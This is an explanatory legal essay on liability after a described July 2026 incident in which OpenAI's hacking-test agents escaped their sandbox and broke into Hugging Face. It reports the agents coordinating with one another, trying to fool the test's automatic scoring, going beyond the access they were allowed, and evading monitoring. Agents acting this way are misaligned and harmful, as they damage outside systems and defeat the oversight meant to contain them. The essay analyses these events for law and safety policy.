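# The standard of care when an AI lab's containment fails

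## What containment is, how it failed in July 2026, and what a negligence claim must show

AI laboratories test their most capable models inside closed computing environments, so that nothing a model does during a test affects anyone outside. In July 2026, one of these environments failed while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they could carry out long sequences of actions on a computer without a person approving each step. Some of these agents reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. Whether OpenAI is legally responsible for their actions depends largely on negligence law, which makes people and companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

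### The July 2026 event

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed later against OpenAI, puts the attack at roughly two and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions. This timeline is longer because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services.

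Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and acknowledged that the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its internal systems, which nothing yet connected to Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and the two companies confirmed the link by comparing evidence. California's complaint shortens this sequence, stating that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's fuller chronology, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement,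 but identified the attacker through its own alert and the later exchange with Hugging Face.

The best figures for scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures are estimates. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with some 1,300 very long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable, and they knew that a small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

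The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI at first believed they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly looking for details of the automatic scoring so that they could fool it.

### Why a lab would run such a test

A lab releasing a model needs to know what the model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI tests hacking ability before release to decide which safeguards the product needs. In July it used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) counts tests for dangerous abilities among the precautions a developer can take. A test that goes wrong is therefore hard to judge, since a lab that never ran one might look even more careless. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort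 Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability may discourage labs from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

Labs sometimes remove safeguards for these tests. Commercial models have filters that block dangerous requests and training that leads them to refuse such requests. With these in place, a low score may reveal little about the underlying model, which a determined user might one day reach by getting round the safeguards. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on the incident, explained that it had left the filters off to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability. For the same reason, it gave some agents far more computation for reasoning than its customers can buy. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the models were instructed to hack but "were not told to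 leave the building".

Filters and refusals act on the model's behaviour, while containment acts on its surroundings. Once a lab has switched off the filters and refusals, safety depends almost entirely on containment.

### What containment consists of

Containment is the set of technical and organisational measures that keep a model under test from acting on systems outside the test. The main measure is isolation, usually in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out the actions a model chooses and restricts whether they can affect the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but both kinds of isolation failed.

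Complete isolation is rarely practical because agents need software from outside to do their work. So labs leave narrow openings and restrict which services an agent can reach through them, with which passwords, and for what purpose. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its controls "balanced security and utility" given the threat as it understood it at the time. Each opening is a compromise that a court might later examine.

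Monitoring is the backup for when isolation and access limits fail. It includes automatic alerts, the people who read them, records of what the agents did and, for models that reason in writing, a check on that reasoning. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July the monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the test.

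Someone must also be able to stop the run, but that ability is of little use if they do not know there is anything to stop. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the test environment's outside connections, and by 25 July it had halted all use of the model that had done most of the damage. None of this affected the attack, which had ended a week earlier, after Hugging Face had found the intruders and many of the agents' runs had terminated.

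A containment failure is an event in which a model acts on outside systems despite these measures, whether or not harm follows. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed failures besides the one in July 2026. The term describes a result and doesn't imply that the lab was at fault, though public argument after July tended to infer fault from the result. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, writes that enthusiasts and people who fear human extinction from AI both attributed the break-in to the models' strength, while many security specialists blamed a bad sandbox. Klonick sides with the specialists. In a negligence claim, the models' strength could help either side, because it may have made the escape harder to anticipate but may equally have been the reason a careful lab would have built stronger containment.

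### The five elements

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in an American court, it would have to establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual cause, scope of liability and damage. The claim would fail if any one of these were missing.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid a given kind of harm to a given class of people. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, for personal injury and property damage, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Hugging Face's claim would therefore not fail just because it had no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face would argue that a lab endangers the owners of every connected system when it runs hacking agents on a network with any route to the internet. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial, and that courts are much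 more reluctant to recognise duties to prevent financial loss.

Two years before the event, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which researchers assessing a model prompt it to write a computer worm that escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that existing law would make the company liable. But they found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, so the example illustrates how existing principles might apply and is far from a precedent.

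The duty of care determines whether the defendant owed this claimant any care, and the standard of care determines how much, based on what a reasonable actor would have done in the defendant's position. People often confuse the two, for example by saying that OpenAI "had a duty to watch the test around the clock." If OpenAI owed a duty, it was to take reasonable care, and whether that required around-the-clock monitoring in July 2026 is a question about the standard. The distinction affects who decides. American judges rule on duty, while juries normally decide whether a defendant met the standard, so a party that gets monitoring treated as a question of duty moves the decision from the jury to the judge.

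Breach is conduct that falls below the standard. Ordinarily the claimant must do more than prove the escape; it must identify something the lab did or failed to do and show that a reasonable lab would have acted differently. In the July case, the possible breaches include the openings in the sandbox, the missing filters, the very large reasoning budgets and the arrangements for handling alerts. What OpenAI allegedly knew beforehand would bear on all of them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), which applies English law to the same facts, suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw that let the agents out was not reasonably evident to it. Klonick argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its own containment. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Klonick is criticizing the decisions that left so much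 depending on the flawed software, rather than the failure to spot the flaw.

Factual cause links the breach to the harm, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the careless act. A court applies this test to each alleged failing separately. With AI, it can be hard to establish who did what. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a person whose bank details an AI system helped to steal may never learn that AI was involved. In this case, establishing who did what is unusually easy, because the credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

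It is harder to show what would have happened if the lab had taken reasonable care. With monitoring, for example, the answer depends on when an alert would have come. About three days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the first commands they ran on Hugging Face's servers. An alert on 9 July could have prevented the break-in if somebody had been ready to act on it, but an alert on 12 July could only have shortened it.

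The missing safeguards raise a similar problem. After the event, OpenAI found in new experiments that giving the models the instructions and supporting software of its commercial coding product could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than one per cent of its earlier level. A claimant would rely heavily on that result. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it could add that a test under commercial conditions does not measure maximum ability. That argument supports omitting a filter that blocks hacking outright, since the filter would have blocked the test, but it is weaker for an instruction to stay within bounds, which does not obviously spoil a measurement of hacking skill.

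A careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. This limit is called scope of liability or, in many American courts, proximate cause. If the carelessness lay in letting hacking agents near other people's computers, a break-in at another company is clearly that kind of harm. Suppose instead that a Hugging Face engineer had crashed the car while driving to the office that weekend to deal with the intrusion. The crash would not have happened without the escape, but a court would probably not hold OpenAI liable for it. The agents also used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and they exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI might argue that these lapses were the real cause. In most American states, any carelessness by Hugging Face could at least reduce the damages it recovered.

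The last element is damage. Negligence law compensates actual loss, so a near miss gives nobody a claim. Hugging Face reported that it had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its later reconstruction lists five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded that sum and the release of the agents' records, and notes that neither demand was a lawsuit. The difficulty in court would be that most of these losses are staff time and professional fees. Lawyers call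 financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property pure economic loss, and negligence law limits compensation for it most strictly.

### Who decides

American courts divide these elements between judge and jury. The judge decides whether a duty exists, because the answer is a rule of law that will also apply to other labs. The jury decides breach, factual cause, the amount of compensation and usually scope of liability. The judge tells the jurors to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done in the circumstances, but does not give them a list of required precautions. Jurors who may know nothing about computer security must therefore decide whether a particular sandbox met that standard.

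Judges also decide breach or cause themselves when reasonable jurors could give only one answer. Hugging Face would therefore need enough evidence of breach to persuade a reasonable jury, and most of that evidence would be in OpenAI's files. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adapt a rule from product liability law, so that a claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of breach if a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. Breaking into a company's servers seems like a natural case for this rule. Even then, the jury could find that the lab had taken enough care.

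Foreseeability is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm. Judges consider it when they rule on duty, and juries consider it again when they decide breach and scope of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when their real reason is that making the defendant pay for it seems unfair.

English courts almost never use juries in negligence cases. A judge alone decides every element and gives written reasons, so an appeal court can see how the judge reached the conclusion on breach. An American jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict. In both countries, most claims settle before judgment, based on the lawyers' guesses about what a judge or jury would decide.

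Whoever decides the case will already know that the agents got out, which the lab did not know when it designed the test. How much care did the lab owe outsiders at the design stage? How can people who know the outcome judge that care, and distinguish a failure that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed from one that a careful lab would have prevented? After a first containment failure, what does the law require of a lab before it runs the next test?

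## Whether carelessness must be proved, and for which losses

All three questions assume that Hugging Face would have to prove carelessness. For a few activities, American law instead imposes strict liability, meaning liability for harm without proof of carelessness. If a construction company's blasting throws rock through a neighbour's roof, the company pays for the roof even if it took every precaution. Some law professors want courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to the most capable AI models.

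Even under strict liability, Hugging Face would struggle to recover most of its losses, because they would be staff time and professional fees. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, seldom makes strangers pay for these.

### The tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts impose strict liability on activities they consider "abnormally dangerous", or "ultrahazardous" in older cases. To decide which activities qualify, they draw on the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the case law. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second), from 1977, gives judges six factors to weigh:

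- whether the activity carries a high risk of harm to other people, their land or their belongings
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is not "a matter of common usage"
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A claimant does not have to win on all six factors. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, has only two requirements, but the claimant must meet both. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Each state decides which version to follow, and California's courts have mostly used the older six-factor list.

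Under either test, much depends on how one describes the activity. Using AI is very common, but training a frontier model is not. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has made the fullest case for strict liability, argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage because they need so much computing power. On that view, the only question left under the newer test is how much risk remains after reasonable care. A comment in the Restatement (Third) makes Weil's argument less certain. It counts gas mains and electricity lines as common usage, even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings in a town. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities will spread as more developers learn to build such models.

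In the July case, Hugging Face could describe the activity much more narrowly, as running agents told to hack, with their filters off, on machines with a route to the internet. Very few organisations do that. The narrow description also avoids a rule that protects many AI companies, because a lab running its own test is a user rather than a seller. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to people who use them.

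The requirement of physical harm is harder to meet. Hacking agents could cause such harm, for example by shutting down a hospital's equipment, but the July attack injured nobody. Strict liability also has a limit on scope, like the one in negligence. It covers only the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous. If a hacking test is abnormally dangerous because it endangers hospitals, the rule may not cover a forensic investigator's bill.

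### The argument from imperfect safeguards

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues for strict liability based on the industry's own account of its models. The models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems. Guardrails help, but they will always have gaps, because the models are complex, do not behave the same way every time and accept almost any input. Even a careful developer therefore leaves some risk to digital infrastructure. Tort law already has a strict liability rule for activities that remain seriously risky despite reasonable care, and Porcaro would apply it here. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what a careful lab would have done, and the companies would bear costs that they now leave to others.

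The weak step in Porcaro's argument is from "some risk remains" to "ultrahazardous", since driving also leaves some risk. The Restatement tests require the remaining risk to be high, or highly significant, and Porcaro does not estimate it for a well-run test. The July incident does not provide that estimate either. Porcaro calls it a "perfect example", but also describes a model tested "with few safeguards", and an escape from a poorly guarded test is little evidence of how often well-guarded ones would fail.

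A federal appeals court rejected strict liability on similar grounds in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). A toxic, flammable chemical had leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on decontamination. Judge Richard Posner held that the chemical's manufacturer was not strictly liable for shipping it. Careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

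This reasoning is awkward for both sides in a containment case. The more convincingly Hugging Face proved that ordinary precautions would have held the agents, the weaker its argument for strict liability would become. But if OpenAI answered a negligence claim by insisting that no reasonable precaution could have held them, it would supply the premise Porcaro needs. A sensible claimant would plead both theories, because OpenAI's defence against one would strengthen the other.

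Weil's main argument concerns harms that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however careful he was. A manuscript Weil posted in July 2026, which Ramakrishnan discusses at length, explains why negligence law might let such harms go uncompensated. Courts look for a missing precaution, such as another round of testing, and don't ask whether the defendant should have carried on the activity at all. If a model does harm through behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, the court will find no missing precaution and the victim will not be compensated. Strict liability would make the lab pay for that harm anyway, which would give it a reason to run fewer dangerous tests and to make its tests safer.

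Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to go ahead can itself be negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played somewhere without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. American courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. California's standard jury instruction does not distinguish between doing something carelessly and doing it at all. Ramakrishnan also searched for AI developers who had defended a lawsuit over dangerous model behaviour by calling the behaviour impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The defendants all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

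That reply works best for the release of a dangerous product. A jury would find it harder to say that a lab should never have tested a model's hacking ability, since the test is meant to make the eventual release safer. But Weil's gap is also narrower for tests than for releases, because a lab that cannot predict what its agents will do can still take the ordinary precaution of running them on machines with fewer outside connections.

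### What strict liability would discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that AI has large benefits for people who never pay the developer. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes, but earns only part of the value it creates, will provide too little of its service. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, or a medical chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If the developer had to pay in every such case, it would make its models refuse far more often than is good for the public.

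Defenders of strict liability reply that if an activity benefits outsiders, the government should subsidise the benefits and still charge for the harms. Ramakrishnan quotes Weil and the economist Steven Shavell making this argument, but doubts that any government could calculate such a subsidy for a technology with so many uses. A general subsidy also would not remove the incentive to withhold useful features, because even a heavily subsidised developer would have reason to block a useful piece of code if it had to pay for every misuse of it. Only a subsidy tied to particular abilities in particular circumstances would offset that incentive, and Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to enact one.

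These objections are much weaker against strict liability for containment failures alone. The public gains nothing when a test agent gets into another company's servers, and a lab that had to pay for escapes would have no reason to make its chatbot less helpful. It would isolate its tests better or run fewer of them. Fewer tests would be a loss, but a subsidy is practical here because a government could pay for secure testing facilities without estimating the value of every use of AI. Ramakrishnan concedes that a strict rule confined to flagrant malfunctions might largely avoid the objection about outside benefits, but prefers to ease the claimant's burden of proof within negligence.

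Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could clearly define which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Suppose that a model able to attack critical infrastructure on its own qualifies. It is then unclear whether a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code also qualifies, or one that can find them only in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, which negligence law already weighs. A rule about tests could avoid some of this difficulty by defining an activity instead of an ability, such as running agents that have had their safeguards removed and been told to hack. But that rule would not cover an agent that escaped during a routine task.

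The argument about insolvency is that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, further harm costs it nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety regimes. The last two columns of this table are derived from Ramakrishnan's figures and assume that a strictly liable company loses everything if the disaster happens.

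| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic regime is the cheapest for the company, at $60 million including the expected loss. The advanced regime would cost it $75 million, although it would save everyone else another $1 billion in expected harm. Under negligence, a company that paid for the advanced regime might escape liability altogether, if a court accepted that regime as reasonable care. The advanced regime would then cost the company $50 million in total, making it the cheapest choice.

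The figures do not support Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. That regime costs $200 million, twice what the company can expect to lose if it takes no precautions, so the threat of losing its assets could never make the regime worth buying. The argument still favours negligence, but it also shows that no liability rule can do much about the largest disasters.

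*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how American law handles this problem for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but an accident could do more harm than the cap covers. This does not affect a claim the size of July's, because the $100 million that Hugging Face demanded would not come close to bankrupting a leading lab.

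Strict liability could also affect what a lab records. If carelessness is irrelevant, the main remaining dispute is whose model caused the harm, and Ramakrishnan argues that this gives companies more reason to avoid producing evidence of cause. Such evidence mattered in the July case, where files left behind by OpenAI's own agents revealed the link to the company. A lab that expected to pay whether or not it was careless might keep fewer files, unless the law required it to keep them.

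Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo is probably right, especially about losses like Hugging Face's. The older Restatement's list of factors lets a judge count AI's value as a reason against strict liability. The newer test drops that factor but requires physical harm, which would defeat most claims over a data breach. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage, and says only that courts might extend it.

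Legislatures can act without waiting for the courts. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, citing cyberattacks by rogue agents.

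### Products, employees and reservoirs

Product liability also lets some claimants win without proving carelessness. It makes a business that sells or distributes a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot was one. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI is similar enough to traditional products that existing law needs only refinement, and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

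That might help to show what was wrong with a model, but it doesn't help a claimant attacked by a model that was never on sale. A lab that tests a model on its own computers hasn't sold or distributed it. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap where a thief steals a model from a lab's storage, or where a lab lends one to an outside tester without checking who works there. Courts have extended product liability to leased goods, but only for businesses in a commercial chain of supply. Ramakrishnan warns that if courts dropped the commercial requirement to make labs liable, they might also make liable a hobbyist who puts a free model into a free app. Europe's new product liability directive, which applies from December 2026, expressly covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, and it allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

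Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. Some scholars would hold developers liable for their models in the same way. This theory suits a break-in better than it suits most AI harms. Ramakrishnan thinks it is often hopeless to ask whether a model was negligent, but sees little difficulty in saying that an agent intended to do something. The agents in July were also trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, which looks much like acting in the course of their work. But models, unlike employees, are not legal persons, and Ramakrishnan expects many courts to refuse to go that far. The rule would also not cover others whose carelessness contributed, such as an outside testing firm, because the agent does not work for them.

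Under the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a defendant can be liable for an escape without having been careless. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the courts held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". That wording seems to fit an AI sandbox, but later judges greatly narrowed the rule. Only people with an interest in land can now claim, and they must show that the thing was exceptionally dangerous and the defendant's use of the land extraordinary. They cannot claim for personal injury. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords added that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage. Because the rule concerns neighbouring land, it does not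 fit an agent that travels over the internet to a rented server.

### Losses that spread through other people

Because these alternatives are unavailable or doubtful, Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence and show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care for the kind of loss it suffered. Two cases about physical containment show where courts limit this duty.

In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), virus escaped from the institute's site at Pirbright, England, and infected cattle nearby. The authorities closed the local cattle markets, and auctioneers sued for the commissions they lost while the markets were shut. The court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the institute had been careless and could have foreseen the auctioneers' loss, but it still rejected their claim. Mr Justice Widgery held that the institute owed a duty to the owners of cattle, because the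 virus could damage their property, but not to people who merely did business with them. Otherwise hauliers, dairymen and sellers of cattle feed could also have sued.

California's Supreme Court reached the same result in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). In October 2015 a well at an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles began to leak, and the leak lasted about four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. Businesses within five miles sued the gas company for lost income. The court unanimously held that the company owed them no duty to prevent purely economic losses. It found no principled way to limit such claims, since a business six miles away, or a supplier to a business four miles away, might have lost just as much. It left an exception for special relationships, chiefly where the defendant was carrying out a transaction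 intended to benefit the claimant.

Under these decisions, most people affected by a containment failure have little chance of recovering their losses in negligence. Suppose that Hugging Face had taken its site offline for a week after the attack, and that a small company had missed a deadline because it could not download a model. The company would have no claim in negligence, even though OpenAI could easily have foreseen the loss. Strict liability under the Restatements would not help either, because it is also limited to physical harm.

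### The company that the agents broke into

Hugging Face is in a better position than the auctioneers or the shops, because the agents entered its own systems. In *Weller*, it would be closer to a farmer with infected cattle, though courts are less sure that a compromised server is damaged property than that a sick cow is. If running hostile code on a machine damages it, the cost of rebuilding it is ordinary property damage, and the cost of investigating what happened may be recoverable as a consequence. If not, everything Hugging Face spent is pure economic loss. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, over whether the loss or corruption of data is physical damage.

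OpenAI would rely on *Intel v Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property against intentional interference. It complained of the time employees had spent reading the emails and its staff had spent trying to block them. California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel by four votes to three. The emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked, and the time spent trying to block them did not count as an injury to the computers.

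Hamidi bypassed no security barrier and used Intel's email system for its intended purpose. In the July attack, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the company had to rebuild some of them. A court could follow *Hamidi* and still find that those servers were impaired. But trespass to chattels requires an intentional act, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. The distinction would therefore help Hugging Face only if a court applied it to negligence and treated the rebuilding as repair of damaged property. Repositories that the agents copied but left intact would be harder to treat as damaged property.

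Hugging Face might instead be able to sue for breach of contract. OpenAI was a customer, and Hugging Face's terms of use may have restricted what OpenAI could do on the site. The wording of those terms would determine whether they covered the conduct of test agents that nobody at OpenAI had sent there.

Ramakrishnan would change the law of duty so that developers must guard against creating and releasing agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. In one of the article's examples, which is close to the July case but without the damage, a model repeatedly gets into a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company must spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Ramakrishnan reads *Hamidi* as leaving that company without a remedy in tort. Under the proposal, courts would borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the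 main federal law against hacking, to decide such a case.

The proposal is narrower than a general duty to prevent economic loss, which Ramakrishnan rejects. Someone who teaches programming to a future fraudster should not normally have to pay the fraudster's victims. A developer is closer to the wrong, because it made the agent and its dispositions. Many developers have also promised governments to guard against such behaviour. Ramakrishnan finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision, although their loss was purely economic. The bank allegedly knew or should have known from the banker's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. A lab running a hacking test has more reason than the bank to know of the risk, because it has told its agents to hack.

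The federal hacking statute fits Hugging Face's losses well, because its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. But the statute punishes intentional access, and its provision for private lawsuits expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. OpenAI could fairly object that a court would be deriving a negligence duty from a statute in which Congress had declined to create one. The proposal also mainly concerns released agents, so a court would have to extend it to agents a lab had meant to contain.

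That extension seems reasonable, since a stranger whose servers an agent breaks into is harmed just as much if the lab had hoped to contain the agent. The duty also wouldn't conflict with the *Gas Leak* decision if courts held that labs owed it only to the targets of a break-in. The gas company faced claims from a whole district with no obvious boundary, whereas the victims of a break-in are the owners of the systems the agents entered. Until a court accepts such a duty, Hugging Face's safest claim is for the machines it had to rebuild.

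## Foreseeability: what had to be predictable, and in how much detail

If a court accepted that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, at least for the machines Hugging Face had to rebuild, OpenAI's most natural defence would be that nobody could have predicted what its agents did. As Owen (2009) argues, it makes little sense to call an action wrong if the person who took it could not possibly have contemplated the harm. Whether the defence succeeds depends on in how much detail a careful lab had to predict the harm. Nobody could have forecast the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, but it is much easier to forecast that agents instructed to hack might hack the wrong computer.

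### Duty, breach and scope of liability

Foreseeability comes up at three points in a negligence case. When judges decide whether a duty exists, they ask whether this kind of conduct puts people like the claimant at risk. California's courts ask this about a category of conduct, such as running hacking agents on a connected network, and set aside the details of the particular accident. When jurors decide breach, they ask how likely and how serious a reasonable lab would have expected the harm to be, and whether that justified more precautions. When they decide scope of liability, they ask whether the harm that occurred was among the dangers that made the conduct careless.

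The Restatement (Third) would remove foreseeability from the question of whether a defendant owed a duty. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, explains that its drafters thought judges were taking decisions away from juries by ruling that a defendant owed no duty whenever an accident seemed too unlikely. Section 7 therefore lets judges deny a duty only for a stated reason of principle or policy that covers a whole class of cases. Steenson (2023) notes that foreseeability instead becomes one of several factors in deciding whether the defendant breached a duty.

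In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), a storm blew part of a dismantled trampoline from a yard onto a road, and a driver crashed trying to avoid it. The trial judge dismissed the claim, partly because the trampoline's owners could not have foreseen that it would end up there. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's approach and sent the case back for a jury to decide. According to Zipursky, almost every other state at the time still treated foreseeability as a significant factor in duty. Where that remains true, OpenAI could ask a judge to end a lawsuit early on the ground that the escape was unforeseeable.

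To prove breach, the claimant must show that a reasonable lab would have foreseen the danger, whether or not anyone at this lab did. Zipursky also cites a Restatement comment that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. A lab that said it did not know its agents could escape would have to explain why it had not first tested them on a machine with no outside connections.

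### Foreseeable but unlikely

A harm can be foreseeable but unlikely, and the law does not require precautions against everything a person could imagine. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club could reasonably ignore the small risk of a ball hitting someone on the road outside its ground, though Lord Reid warned against playing where the risk was substantial. Batsmen had hit balls onto the road before, so the club knew it could happen again. But the ball that struck Bessie Stone outside her house had travelled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter thought the evidence showed six balls hit onto the road in 38 years, and most of those would have landed on an empty road.

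OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, which weakens any argument it could make that escapes were just as rare. If each of 20,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of escaping, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one escape would be about 86 per cent. The real chances were not independent, because the agents shared an environment and often a model, and nobody knows the true chance for a single agent. Still, a risk that is remote for each agent may not be remote for the whole test. Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, describe how similar reasoning changed the law in the twentieth century. Once manufacturers were selling goods by the thousand, courts found it easy to say that some would injure somebody.

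Two appeals over one fire in Sydney Harbour show which risks a defendant may ignore. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where men were welding and later caught fire. The wharf's owner sued the ship's operator and lost in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), decided by the Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australian cases. The trial judge had found that the operator could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The oil had also foreseeably fouled the owner's slipways, and under an earlier English rule that damage would have made the operator liable for the fire too. The Privy Council rejected that rule. It held that a careless defendant is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person should have foreseen, and that courts must not judge with "the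 hindsight of a fool", though experiments on jurors suggest that hindsight is hard to set aside.

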